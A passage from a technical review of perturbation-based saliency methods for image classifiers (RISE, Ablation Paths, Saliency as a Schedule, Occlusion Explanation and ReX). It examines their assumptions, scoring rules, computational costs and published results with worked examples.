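RISE shifts the grid randomly for each mask so that cell boundaries don't cut through an object in every mask. This doesn't work for an object much larger than a cell, because some boundary will cut it wherever the grid lies.

"Saliency misattribution" is credit a region gets merely for being visible at the same time as the evidence. Sakowicz shows it with a picture of a dog and a cat. As the share of visible cells rose, the score of an empty cell in the map for "dog" moved closer to the score of the dog's cell. The score of the cat's cell did not, because showing the cat lowered the probability of "dog".

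In the toy model, an idle cell's saliency is always p times that of a needed cell, so it is half as bright at the standard setting of p = 0.5 and 90% as bright when p is 0.9. Using more masks makes the misattribution more even but doesn't lower the shared background level, although Sakowicz expects misattribution to diminish as the number of masks grows. This background doesn't affect the ranking of pixels, but it will mislead anyone who reads the raw values as amounts of evidence. Sakowicz recommends keeping between 20% and 50% of the cells visible.

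Competition between classes can also hide real evidence. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, masks that left most of the picture visible produced a map with a dark area over the eyes and snout. The network also associated those features with pugs and Shih-Tzus, so showing them raised those breeds' probabilities and lowered the bull mastiff's. The face was probably still necessary for recognising the dog.

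### Finer grids and fewer masks

Recent work on RISE has mostly focused on getting more detail out of it or reducing the computation it needs. Koprolin and colleagues used an 18×36 grid over the globe, or 648 cells, and compared maps made from independent sets of masks. The correlation between two maps was about 0.06 with 32 masks per map and 0.68 with 1,024.

Simple sampling noise would produce almost exactly these two figures. If the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of masks, a correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks implies a correlation of 0.06 at 32 masks. By the same rule, a correlation of 0.95 would require about 9,000 masks. Each mask here requires a run of a global weather model, and the calculation has to be repeated for every input variable.

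In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested finer grids on photographs of defective manufactured goods. With the usual 8×8 grid, RISE had done poorly on four networks, with deletion scores between 0.66 and 0.94. They suspected that cells 32 pixels wide were too coarse for small flaws.

| Grid | ResNet18 with attention | Swin-Tiny | DenseNet121 | ViT-Tiny |
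|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 16×16 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 32×32 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Finer grids brought no consistent improvement, and Jia and colleagues conclude that the coarse grid alone does not explain the poor scores. The experiment doesn't quite settle this, because they always used 4,000 masks, which is about 62 per cell on the 8×8 grid but only about four per cell on the 32×32 grid. The added noise may have hidden any gain from the higher resolution. They also tested the finer grids on 50 photographs and the coarse one on 200.

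The 8×8 grid did very well on small (64-pixel-wide) maps of defects in silicon wafers. RISE's deletion scores, where lower is better, were between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four kinds of network, whereas the methods tailored to each network scored between 0.22 and 0.54. Each grid cell is 8 pixels wide on these maps, which Jia and colleagues say is about the size of a defect.

Other work changes how the masks are combined. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) uses random masks to explain why a network places two inputs close together or far apart. It drops RISE's weighting and adds up only the masks with the strongest effects in either direction, counting one group as negative. Using the top and bottom 10% gave nearly the same map as using larger shares. Selecting masks this way reduces noise but saves no computation, because the network must process every mask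 before anyone knows which to keep.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) treats the roughly 8,000 runs per explanation as an obstacle to real-time use and proposes a more efficient method based on Sobol indices, which divide the variation in an output among the inputs that cause it. For microscope images of tissue, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) suggests stratified sampling, which spreads the masks more evenly over the possibilities than random sampling does. It also asks researchers to report the number and size of their masks, which seems a minimum given how much both affect the map.

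### Cell size, averages and the fill

RISE assumes that the evidence is visible at the scale of a cell, about a sixth of the photograph's width. The intuition behind the interpolation, according to *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020), is that a pixel close to an important pixel is often important too. This is reasonable for a dog's face, but if a classifier relies on a thin watermark, the map will give nearly the same value to whatever lies beside the watermark. Evidence much larger than a cell is also a problem, because few masks show all of it.

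RISE also assumes that an average effect is a sufficient summary. From one number per pixel, a reader can't tell whether two high-scoring regions have to appear together or whether either would do. And because the average is taken over photographs with half their content hidden, it describes how the network behaves on those images. The same region might make no difference when the whole photograph is visible.

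Finally, RISE assumes that its fill is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues describe dimming pixels to zero, which is black. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that if a program applies the mask after preprocessing, the fill is whatever colour zero represents at that stage. Preprocessing often subtracts an average colour, which makes that average the fill, so two programs can follow the same formula but hide pixels with different colours.

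Dimming a pixel may not hide it from the network. Sakowicz darkened 50 ImageNet photographs evenly and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough for the correct class to rank first in 90% of cases. RISE would count a region at that brightness as 40% visible, even though the region may still provide nearly all the information needed for classification. Koprolin and colleagues blend in a smoothed copy of the weather data instead of black, presumably because zero humidity or zero temperature would itself be an extreme forecast input.

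The fill may also explain part of the trouble with the manufactured goods. The class being explained was "defective", and a blank patch on a metal nut could easily look like a defect. If so, the score would stay high under almost every mask, and the map would contain little besides counting noise. The deletion test would also be less reliable, because blanking out the true flaw would create a new one. Jia and colleagues found that RISE's maps overlapped the real defects better than Grad-CAM's did on three of the four networks, even though RISE's deletion scores were much worse. This is consistent with a problem more in the test than in the maps, but the overlap was low for both methods, at 0.21 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

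## Ablation Paths: a nested sequence of smoothed masks

Ablation Paths, which Sagemüller and Verdier proposed in 2022 and revised in 2023, searches for masks of every size together and requires them to nest, whereas Extremal Perturbations searches for each mask size separately. The sequence starts with the whole photograph and replaces more and more of it until only the fill remains. The order in which the pixels disappear gives the saliency map.

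Sagemüller and Verdier define a mask value as the share of a pixel that the fill replaces. A value of 0 therefore keeps the pixel and 1 replaces it, the reverse of the convention in the other methods. With φ for the mask, the blended image is

(1 − φ) · x + φ · fill

### What counts as a path

An ablation path gives a mask φ(t) for every time t from 0 to 1, subject to these conditions:

φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1 at every pixel

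φ(s) ≤ φ(t) at every pixel whenever s < t

average of φ(t) over the image = t

The first line makes the path start at the untouched photograph and end at the fill. The second requires the path to be monotone, so it never restores a pixel it has replaced. The third sets a constant speed, so at t = 0.3 the path has replaced 30% of the image. Without this condition, a path could get a high average score by staying near the original photograph for most values of t.

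Suppose a photograph of a bird consists of four equal parts, and a path replaces the sky first and the head last.

| t | Sky | Branch | Body | Head | Probability of "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

Averaging 1 − φ over the whole path gives a saliency map, in which each pixel's value is the share of the path over which it stays visible. If each part fades steadily during its quarter of the path, the sky gets 0.125, the branch 0.375, the body 0.625 and the head 0.875. These values average 0.5, and constant speed guarantees the same average for every photograph. The map can rank the parts of an image, but its overall brightness does not depend on how much evidence the image contains.

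The path contains more information than this map. A reader can find where the probability falls and compare the blended images just before and after the drop. Sagemüller and Verdier consider this one of the method's main advantages, since attribution methods often disagree and it is hard to measure how faithful any one map is.

### Four ways to score a path

The retaining score is the average class score along the path:

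retaining score = ∫₀¹ f( (1 − φ(t)) · x + φ(t) · fill ) dt

For the bird, this value is about 0.73. A high value means that the model still predicts the class when most of the image is gone, so the path must remove the important parts last. The measure is close to the insertion score of Petsiuk and colleagues computed in reverse, with soft masks instead of binary ones. A good insertion score is weak evidence that a path made this way is good, because the search has already optimised nearly the same quantity.

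The dissipating score is instead high for paths along which the class score stays low. The best such path starts by removing the parts whose removal lowers the class score most, as in the deletion game.

In *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured how far these two aims conflict. Their method, SAMP, builds a path one batch of pixels at a time, always choosing the pixels with the largest effect predicted from the gradient. On 100 ImageNet photographs, a map from a path that removed pixels had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.659. A map from a path that restored pixels had a much better insertion score, 1.330, but a worse deletion score, 0.199. Adding the two maps gave a deletion score of 0.159 and an insertion score of 1.056. These scores are evidently not average probabilities, since some exceed 1.

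The contrastive score in Ablation Paths asks one order of pixels to do both jobs:

contrastive score = ∫₀¹ [ f(image masked with φ(t)) − f(image masked with 1 − φ(t)) ] dt

The mask 1 − φ(t) replaces exactly what φ(t) keeps. Suppose the probability of "bird" is 0.30 without the head, 0.02 without the head and body, and 0.01 with only the sky left. The second term then averages about 0.20, and the contrastive score is about 0.53. A background that supports the class lowers this score, because the class probability stays higher when the supposedly important parts are removed.

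For the boundary-straddling score, the search adjusts two paths together. One keeps the class score high, the other keeps it low, and an extra term rewards closeness between them. The aim is to find pairs of very similar masks on opposite sides of the classifier's decision boundary. The published formula adds λ times the distance between the paths, so λ must be negative to reward closeness.

### Older methods as special cases

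If a classifier answers only yes or no, the retaining score reduces to the area of a single mask. Let f be 1 while the label survives and 0 afterwards, and suppose that the label changes once, at time T. The score is then

∫₀¹ f dt = T

Because the path has constant speed, T is also the share of the image replaced when the label changes. Maximising the score therefore means finding the largest area that the fill can replace without changing the label, which is the preservation game. Optimising the dissipating score likewise means finding the smallest area whose replacement changes the label, as in the deletion game, which Meaningful Perturbation approaches with a penalty on size.

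In this case, the rest of the path adds no reliable information. Any order of replacement scores equally well as long as the label stays the same until T, so the ranking within the replaced region is arbitrary. The extra detail in an ablation path comes from gradual changes in a numerical score.

The argument also fails if the label changes more than once. A path that loses the label at t = 0.3, regains it at 0.5 and loses it permanently at 0.8 has a score of 0.6, but the largest area it replaces while keeping the label is 0.8.

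Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, corresponds to a straight path, φ(t) = t at every pixel. The whole photograph fades evenly into the fill, and the importance of pixel i is

(xᵢ − fillᵢ) × average of gᵢ along the path

where gᵢ is again the rate at which the score rises with that pixel's value. These amounts add up to the difference between the score of the photograph and the score of the fill.

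Other paths divide the same total differently among the inputs, as Zhang and colleagues stress in their paper on SAMP. For example, suppose a model multiplies two inputs, with (0, 0) as the fill and (1, 1) as the input. The straight path gives each input half the credit. A path that changes the first input completely before changing the second gives all the credit to the second, because the product stays at 0 while the second input is 0.

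Ablation Paths and Integrated Gradients share a starting point, the straight path, and are also related through their gradients. Raising the mask value at pixel i changes the score at the rate −gᵢ · (xᵢ − fillᵢ), and averaging this rate over the straight path gives the Integrated Gradients map with its sign reversed. A search that starts from the straight path therefore begins, on average, by preserving the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks highest. Later steps depart from that map because the gradients change as the masks change.

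### How the search runs

Starting from the straight path, the search repeats these steps:

1. Blend the photograph with the fill using about 20 masks spaced along the path, and run the classifier on each blend.
2. Use the gradients to change each mask in the direction that improves the chosen score.
3. Smooth every mask with a Gaussian filter.
4. Keep the values between 0 and 1, and push intermediate values towards the nearer end.
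5. Correct any pixel whose value falls between one mask and the next.
6. Adjust the timing so that the average of φ(t) is t again.

The published pseudocode subtracts the gradient in step 2, which would lower the retaining score, so the sign has to be a plus.

Step 4 pushes every pixel towards being either fully kept or fully replaced. Sagemüller and Verdier call this end state saturation and the pushing "pinching". Without pinching, a path that selects nothing can still score highly because of half-faded images. For example, the straight path fades every pixel equally, yet with black as the fill, most of the ImageNet photographs that Sakowicz darkened would keep their label until about t = 0.6.

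The last two steps make simple corrections, first to the order of each pixel's values and then to the speed at which the masks replace the image. If a pixel's values along the path are 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 1, averaging the two that are out of order gives 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If successive masks replace 20% and 60% of the image, blending them equally gives a mask that replaces 40%. A blend of two nested masks always fits between them, so correcting the speed does not undo the correction to the order.

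The search takes about 50 rounds, or roughly 1,000 runs of the classifier with gradients. Extremal Perturbations takes 4,800 runs for six areas with its default code, so a full path takes little computation for the number of masks it contains.

Like Extremal Perturbations, the method has its own constants for the user to choose: the filter width, the pinching strength, the step size, and the number of masks and rounds.

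### Nesting does not make a mask simple

Requiring the masks to nest restricts how they relate to each other, but not what any one of them looks like. A path can pass through any pattern, including artefacts such as the swirls that Fong and Vedaldi's search drew around the rim of a cup, as long as it replaces the pixels in that pattern before all the others.

Counting bits leads to the same conclusion. A path that replaces one pixel at a time is an ordering of the pixels. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, which can be ordered in 50,176 factorial ways, so specifying one path takes about 711,000 bits. That is 14 times as many as a single mask in which each pixel can be independently kept or removed.

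Ablation Paths uses only about 20 masks, so it does not need a complete ordering of the pixels. Sorting them into 20 equal batches takes about 217,000 bits, whereas choosing the 19 masks between those batches separately would take about 720,000. Nesting therefore removes more than two-thirds of the information in the sequence, but the remainder is still over four times the information in one unrestricted mask. Any further reduction has to come from the Gaussian filter.

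Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimise masks without a filter or anything else that encourages smoothness. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches for five nested soft masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. It starts with the smallest mask and builds each larger one by adding to the one before. The search maximises the class score at every size, and the saliency map is the average of the five masks.

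On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, unconstrained EQO had by far the highest insertion scores of all the methods tested, but also the worst deletion scores. In each pair of figures below, the first is for VGG16 and the second is for ResNet50.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion score left after switching off the usual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.729 / 0.849 | 0.185 / 0.207 | 79% / 82% |
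| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 / 0.590 | 0.117 / 0.121 | 36% / 42% |
| Extremal Perturbations | 0.473 / 0.516 | 0.130 / 0.149 | 37% / 41% |
| RISE | 0.431 / 0.480 | 0.103 / 0.125 | 36% / 38% |

For the last column, Zhang and McMillan looked for the internal features that supported the class in the unaltered photograph. They switched these off one at a time, each time choosing the feature whose removal lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those features switched off. Most methods lost more than half their insertion score, but unconstrained EQO kept about four-fifths of its score. Its masks evidently produced the class score mainly through other features.

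The maps also looked wrong. Zhang and McMillan checked 100 unconstrained maps and found that all were fragmented, meaning the largest connected patch held less than a quarter of the map's top-ranked pixels. On average, the largest patch held only 2.4% of those pixels.

The most telling test of Ablation Paths ran the search on an all-black image, once for each of 999 ImageNet classes, and counted how often the masked image ended up with the requested label. The mask could only blend black with the average colour, so any evidence for the class had to come from the mask's own pattern. The search succeeded for between 92.8% and 100% of the classes on six networks, so a nested sequence of soft masks can evidently produce almost any class label from an image that contains no evidence for it.

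Zhang and McMillan's ClipGrad restricts the network's response rather than the mask's shape. During the search, it cancels any gradient that would move an internal value further from what it was for the original photograph. Its strictest form cut the success rate on black images to 0.1% or less and left none of 300 maps fragmented. ClipGrad can therefore exclude artefacts without a smoothing filter, but it needs access to the network's layers and is designed to favour explanations that resemble the original computation.

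### Blur width as a diagnostic

Sagemüller and Verdier tested how the filter's width affects their results. With little blur, the search found paths with suspiciously high scores, meaning that the classifier still predicted the class after an implausibly large part of the image had been removed. These high scores disappeared once the blur reached about 5 pixels. Accuracy in the pointing game was highest at about 7 pixels.

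If the blur width is the standard deviation of the bell curve, a 5-pixel filter averages over about 314 pixels and a 7-pixel filter over about 616. By this rough estimate, a 224×224 mask can hold about 160 independent values with the 5-pixel filter and 80 with the 7-pixel filter, compared with 50,176 without blur and 49 in a RISE grid. The true number may be lower, because the search applies the filter in every round and so blurs its early changes dozens of times. Pinching has the opposite effect because it makes the edges steeper.

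The score may have fallen because blur removes artefact masks, or because it also prevents a mask from isolating very fine real evidence, such as thin lettering. The pointing results suggest that artefacts are the better explanation for these images. If the fine patterns had mostly been real evidence on the object, removing them should have made the maps worse at finding it, but accuracy continued to improve slightly beyond the blur width at which the suspicious scores disappeared.

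The filter can therefore help test an individual explanation. A user can repeat the search at several widths and compare the scores and maps. A score that is high only with narrow blur depends on fine detail in the mask and is suspect. If the score and the highlighted region both stay similar from, say, 5 to 10 pixels, they do not depend on the exact width. The pointing game is less suitable for choosing a general width, since the best value presumably depends on the size of the objects in the test images.

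Too much blur causes a different problem. Sagemüller and Verdier found that a strong filter can push the highlighted region into a corner of the image, whatever is there. This is probably because blurring a region and then sharpening it at a fixed area tends to shorten its outline, and the image border does not count as part of the outline if the filter treats it neutrally. A disc covering 10% of a 224×224 image has an outline of about 251 pixels in the middle, while a quarter-circle of the same area in a corner has one of only 126. When the classifier's gradients are weak compared with the filter, the region can drift towards a corner, where its outline is shorter.

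If the mask highlights a corner, researchers should therefore repeat the search with less blur before concluding that the model relies on the background. The second search matters because models sometimes do use evidence in corners, such as a watermark or a photographer's name.

### Results in the pointing game

On the first 1,000 images of the test collections, Ablation Paths scored 84.3% on VOC07 and 49.3% on COCO. On the difficult subsets, it scored 64.8% and 41.0%.

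Sagemüller and Verdier say the method can compete with those in the literature. The four figures support this only in part, since they all fall between the scores that Fong and colleagues reported in 2019 for the simple gradient and for Extremal Perturbations, whichever of their two networks is used.

The comparison is rough because the earlier tests used the full collections. With 1,000 images, chance could move an accuracy of 84% up or down by about two points, and one of 49% by about three. On COCO, Ablation Paths is 2.2 points behind the lower of the two Extremal Perturbations scores, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The corresponding gap on the difficult VOC07 images is 11.3 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Even if only 250 of the images were difficult, chance would account for about six points.

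One possible cause is that a path's most salient pixel is the last one it replaces. With 20 masks, that pixel depends mainly on blends in which 90% or more of the photograph has been replaced. The classifier is unlikely to respond reliably to such images, and the filter makes it hard to keep a small region sharp. The peak in Extremal Perturbations came from a sum of several masks, not just the smallest.

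### Saliency as a Schedule

In 2024, Singh and Namboodiri's *Saliency as a Schedule* proposed a second path method, which treats a saliency map as a timetable for revealing the image. They wanted to avoid choosing a mask area or a size penalty. The paper does not cite Ablation Paths. Its masks use the ordinary convention, in which 1 keeps a pixel.

The search adjusts a single map with one value per pixel. It smooths this map with a Gaussian filter and applies a pooling step that makes the transitions sharper. It then produces 20 masks from the same map:

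mask k = σ(map − threshold k)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose three pixels have map values of 2, 0 and −2. A threshold of 0 gives them mask values of 0.88, 0.5 and 0.12, and lowering the threshold to −2 raises these to 0.98, 0.88 and 0.5. Every mask value rises when the threshold falls, so the masks nest automatically and the method does not need the repair step that Ablation Paths uses.

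This also limits the information in the sequence to what one smoothed map can hold, because the map determines the order of the pixels for all 20 masks. In Ablation Paths, by contrast, each mask can change shape as long as the masks stay nested.

The program chooses the thresholds so that the masks grow in equal steps, and recalculates the thresholds as the map changes. It measures a mask's size by adding up the squares of its values, so a half-visible pixel counts as a quarter of a pixel. A mask with a nominal size of 25% could therefore show the whole image at half strength. Singh and Namboodiri report that, in practice, most regions of their masks are either almost fully visible or almost fully suppressed, but the size rule alone does not ensure this.

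The search can maximise the class score as the masks reveal the image, minimise it as they hide the image, or do both. Doing both serves the same purpose as the contrastive score. The method blurs the hidden parts, as in Extremal Perturbations, and does not penalise area.

Singh and Namboodiri tested the combined version on three collections of small images, using Rong and colleagues' neighbour-based fill. They summarised each method by its insertion score minus its deletion score. With the VGG16 network, the combined version scored 0.615 on CIFAR-10 and 0.526 on CIFAR-100. The next best method, guided backpropagation, which traces a modified gradient back to the pixels, scored 0.469 and 0.391. Across two networks and all three collections, Saliency as a Schedule came first on 15 of 18 measures. The three it lost were all on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

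These results provide little evidence of how the method compares with other mask searches. The numerical tests included only Grad-CAM and gradient-based methods, on images no larger than 32×32 pixels. For ImageNet, Singh and Namboodiri show examples in which Extremal Perturbations highlights one region while their own map is more detailed, but they give no scores. The ImageNet search also takes a lot of computation, since 800 steps with 20 masks each require 16,000 runs of the classifier with gradients.

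Ablation Paths also uses the mask schedule to explain the network's intermediate layers. It searches for the regions that most quickly restore a layer's original values, rather than those that most quickly raise the class score. In a picture of a dog and a cat, both animals influenced an earlier layer of VGG16, but the cat's influence faded in later layers and the final class score depended mainly on the dog. The evidence comes from only two pictures, but it suggests that a map for a class can miss regions that affect earlier layers and have little effect on the final score.

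### One order and one crossing

Both path methods assume that a single nested order can describe the evidence at every scale. Singh and Namboodiri explicitly assume that a region that is important by itself should remain important when more of the image is visible. This assumption seems reasonable when a bird's head is the best small region and the whole bird is the best large one.

Nesting fails when the best large region does not contain the best small one. Suppose a logo covering 5% of an image gives a class probability of 0.6, while another object covering 20% gives 0.95 but is useless until most of it is visible. Separate searches would choose the logo at 5% and the object at 20%. A nested path that keeps the logo longest has room for only three-quarters of the object at 20%, and one that keeps the object longest scores poorly at 5%. The method selects the path with the better average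 score, and the resulting map ranks one region above the other without showing that each was the best choice at some size.

The non-overlapping masks that Byra and Skibbe found make this a practical concern, because an ablation path can show only one order per search.

The reduction to a single area also assumes that the label changes only once along the path. Class scores do not always fall steadily as an image disappears. Singh and Namboodiri saw the score rise as their masks revealed the relevant regions and then drop as the rest of the image appeared, and the SAMP experiments showed a small drop at the end of the path. These rises and falls need not change the label, but the average along a path can hide them. Plotting the score against t shows them without running the model again.

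Ablation Paths relies on the filter to remove artefacts. Two results support this. The suspicious scores disappeared, and when Zhang and McMillan tested with the usual features switched off, the smooth masks of Extremal Perturbations behaved much like the maps from other methods. Neither rules out broad patterns that fool a network, because the filter leaves a smooth dark blotch almost unchanged. Running the search on an all-black image with the filter in place would test for such patterns directly.

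## Occlusion Explanation: dividing only the regions that matter

Occlusion Explanation starts with very simple masks and adds detail only where it helps, whereas Ablation Paths starts with masks that can take almost any shape and simplifies them with a filter. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) introduced the method in *Explanations for Occluded Images*. It cuts a photograph into four rectangles, tests which of them the classification depends on, and divides only those into smaller rectangles. The tests require only the predicted label, not the class scores that RISE uses.

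They designed the method for photographs in which something blocks part of the object, such as a person walking in front of a bus or dirt on the lens, so the visible evidence may lie in separate pieces. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor called ReX, which follows the same plan but divides the image more finely and defines responsibility differently.

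### Causes, witness sets and responsibility

The definitions adapt a theory of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In the 2021 version, a pixel is a cause of the label if there is a set of other pixels, called a witness set, that meets two conditions:

- Hiding any part of the witness set, or all of it, leaves the label unchanged.
- Hiding the whole witness set together with the pixel changes the label.

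A pixel's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of pixels in its smallest witness set. If hiding the pixel alone changes the label, its smallest witness set is empty and its responsibility is 1. A pixel with no witness set has responsibility 0.

An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when a fill colour replaces all the others. "Minimal" means that no smaller set within it also keeps the label, so one photograph can have several explanations of different sizes.

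Witness sets make it possible to identify both dogs in the photograph where the sliding grey square identifies neither. With one dog hidden, hiding the other changes the label. Each dog is therefore the other's witness set, and if each counts as a single part, both have a responsibility of 1/2.

ReX instead gives each pixel a "sufficient responsibility" of 1/n, where n is the number of pixels in the smallest explanation that contains that pixel. The table applies both definitions to whole parts of an object.

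| What the classifier needs | 2021 responsibility | 2026 sufficient responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two dogs | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| A wheel and handlebars together | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| A face, or a body and tail together | 1/2 each | Face 1, body 1/2, tail 1/2 |

The 2021 definition gives the highest values to parts that the classifier cannot do without, as in the deletion game, while the 2026 definition gives them to parts that are sufficient on their own, as in the preservation game. The 2026 definition suits the method better because the method's last step looks for a sufficient set of pixels. However, the 2026 pseudocode still counts hidden parts, which would give the wheel and handlebars 1 each, while the paper's worked example gives 1/2 to each of two superpixels that are both necessary.

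### From four rectangles to a set of pixels

The search runs as follows:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles, the superpixels.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible and hidden superpixels, and record whether the label survives.
3. Calculate each superpixel's responsibility from these results.
4. Divide each superpixel with a responsibility above zero into four, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller parts.
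5. Stop when the parts are small enough or all four have the same responsibility.
6. Spread each superpixel's responsibility evenly over its pixels.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 with new random cuts, and average the results.
8. Starting with every pixel hidden, reveal pixels from the most responsible down until the label returns.

The last step comes from an earlier paper, *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019), which ranked pixels with a technique that software engineers use to find faulty code.

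Suppose the four superpixels contain an animal's face, its body, its tail and some sky, and the classifier needs either the face or the body and tail together. The label survives in 10 of the 16 combinations. The sky has no responsibility, so the 2021 method divides the other three superpixels. With its default settings, ReX follows only the smallest-area combination that keeps the label, which here would usually be the face.

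The two versions also seem to treat the rest of the photograph differently while dividing a superpixel. The 2021 pseudocode, read literally, leaves the rest visible. If two dogs lie in separate superpixels, the second dog would then preserve the label no matter how much of the first the search hid, so every part of the first would get a responsibility of zero. ReX hides everything outside the combination it is following. If that combination contains two superpixels, ReX divides one while keeping the other intact, then does the reverse.

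*Explanations for Occluded Images* states that removing any pixel from the final set would change the label. Step 8 does not guarantee this. If the top-ranked pixel is useless and the second is enough alone, the procedure returns both. The 2026 paper claims only that the set is sufficient and close to minimal. On 4×4-pixel images, where all 65,536 subsets can be checked, the 2021 method found the best possible explanation in more than 96% of cases.

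### Counting the tests

A 224×224 image needs eight rounds of division to reach single pixels, because seven halvings leave parts 1.75 pixels wide. Each group of four superpixels takes 16 tests, counting the combinations with everything visible and everything hidden. If the search divides one superpixel per round, it needs 8 × 16 = 128 tests. If it divides all four every time, the number of groups is

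1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁷ = 21,845

which takes about 350,000 tests. The table compares this with the stopping rules in the two papers, assuming that every cut divides a superpixel evenly.

| Stopping rule | Rounds | Tests, dividing one part per round | Tests, dividing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts narrower than a tenth of the image (2021) | 4 | 64 | 1,360 |
| Parts smaller than 10 pixels in area (ReX) | 7 | 112 | 87,376 |
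| Single pixels | 8 | 128 | 349,520 |

These figures are for one set of random cuts. The 2021 experiments used 50 sets, and ReX uses 20 by default. With 20 sets, ReX would need about 2,240 tests if it followed one superpixel per round, and about 1.7 million if every part mattered. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks for ResNet50. The method is therefore practical only if it can ignore most of the image.

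Searching through every subset of pixels is impractical. Chockler and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given set is an explanation is co-NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

Dividing the image in this way also limits the information in the map. If ReX follows one of 15 non-empty combinations in each of seven rounds, its choices contain about 27 bits. Twenty sets of cuts give about 550 bits, far fewer than the 50,176 in an unrestricted binary mask. The search tries only a few rectangular patterns in each round, so it has little chance to assemble one that fools the network. But ReX's smallest rectangles are about 3 pixels wide, so the final set of pixels can still have a ragged outline.

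### When a large block hides a small one

The saving depends on both papers' stated assumption that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible superpixels. Chockler and colleagues accept that this can fail if unimportant pixels surround important ones, and in 2026 they mention adversarial images as a likely case. They say they do not see this failure in practice, because neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to be related.

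This is plausible for ordinary objects, but the search gives little evidence of its own failures because it never examines the contents of the superpixels it discards. The comparison with exact explanations is better evidence, though it shows little about how errors build up over seven rounds of division, because a 4×4 image takes only two.

The paper's example of a hard case is an object in the middle of the image with both cuts passing through it. Each of the four superpixels contains a quarter of the object, so all four are equally responsible and their scores don't show where to search next. The search then tries different cuts.

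Random cuts usually leave a small object whole. Suppose the object spans the middle 20% of the image in both directions, and one vertical and one horizontal cut fall uniformly at random. Both cuts miss the object with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and both hit it only 4% of the time. About 13 of ReX's 20 sets of cuts would therefore leave the object whole. If the object spans 60% of the image in both directions, only about three would. The search can still make progress if only one cut hits the object, because it can follow two superpixels together.

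The number of random cuts affects the result in other ways. Chockler and colleagues show this with a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person. After one set of cuts, the map is crude. After 10, it has separate peaks on either side of the person, and by 100 the peak around the rear tyre dominates. The rear tyre alone is enough for the label. Another explanation, centred on the front tyre, also needs a small piece of the rear one.

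Random cuts do not help when the evidence is spread over the whole image. Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, give the example of a brain scan labelled "no tumour". A tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so every pixel is equally important to the label and there is no obvious ranking. They suggest explaining the label with a net of healthy pixels spaced so closely that no tumour could fit between them. Occlusion Explanation would have trouble finding this net because most cuts would leave part of it in every superpixel.

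The premise is also less safe because showing more of an object can change the label. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, ResNet50 predicted "ladybug" from a small set of a photograph's pixels. Revealing at most 20 more pixels changed the prediction to "eft", a young newt, although the network labelled the whole photograph "ladybug". A superpixel can therefore fail the test when a smaller part of it would pass, and ReX would not search for that part.

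Requiring only the top label can also produce weak explanations. The same paper describes a washbasin that ResNet50 recognised with a confidence of 0.60. The sufficient set kept that label at only 0.04, because every other class scored lower.

### Are pixels independent?

Both versions treat pixels as causally independent, meaning that changing one pixel does not change any other. Chockler and Halpern call this a non-trivial assumption that "in general, is not true in practice". They point out that if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, a group below it should show an eye. They adopt the assumption because it makes explanations much easier to find, and they say no current method handles causal links between pixels.

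The 2026 paper defends the assumption as an accurate description of images. A classifier receives a grid of numbers, and covering some of them does not alter the rest. The paper gives the example of photographs with coloured patches pasted over them, which are still valid images. On this view, the pixels of a cat's ear and eye are correlated because of how cats are built, but neither group causes the other.

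This defence works for the definitions, because a program can change any pixel without affecting the others. But the network may not respond normally to the result, so artefacts remain a risk. The network learned from photographs in which ears and eyes appear together, and hiding pixels breaks that pattern. When ReX tests a small explanation, it gives the network a photograph with 95% of its pixels hidden, which is much further from the training data than a photograph with one patch over it.

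The defence may not extend to other kinds of data. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) makes the same argument for images but says that independence does not hold for tabular or spectral data, where assuming it could give inaccurate results. The 2026 paper nevertheless lists tabular data and spectroscopy among its plans for ReX.

### Photobombed photographs

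The 2021 experiments focused on partly hidden objects. For one test, Chockler and colleagues created the Photo Bombing collection by covering parts of ImageNet photographs and recording which pixels they covered. A good explanation should avoid these pixels, since they no longer show the object.

More than 60% of the explanations from Occlusion Explanation did not overlap the covered area. This was 20% better than RISE, which came second. Occlusion Explanation also produced consistently smaller explanations than the other methods.

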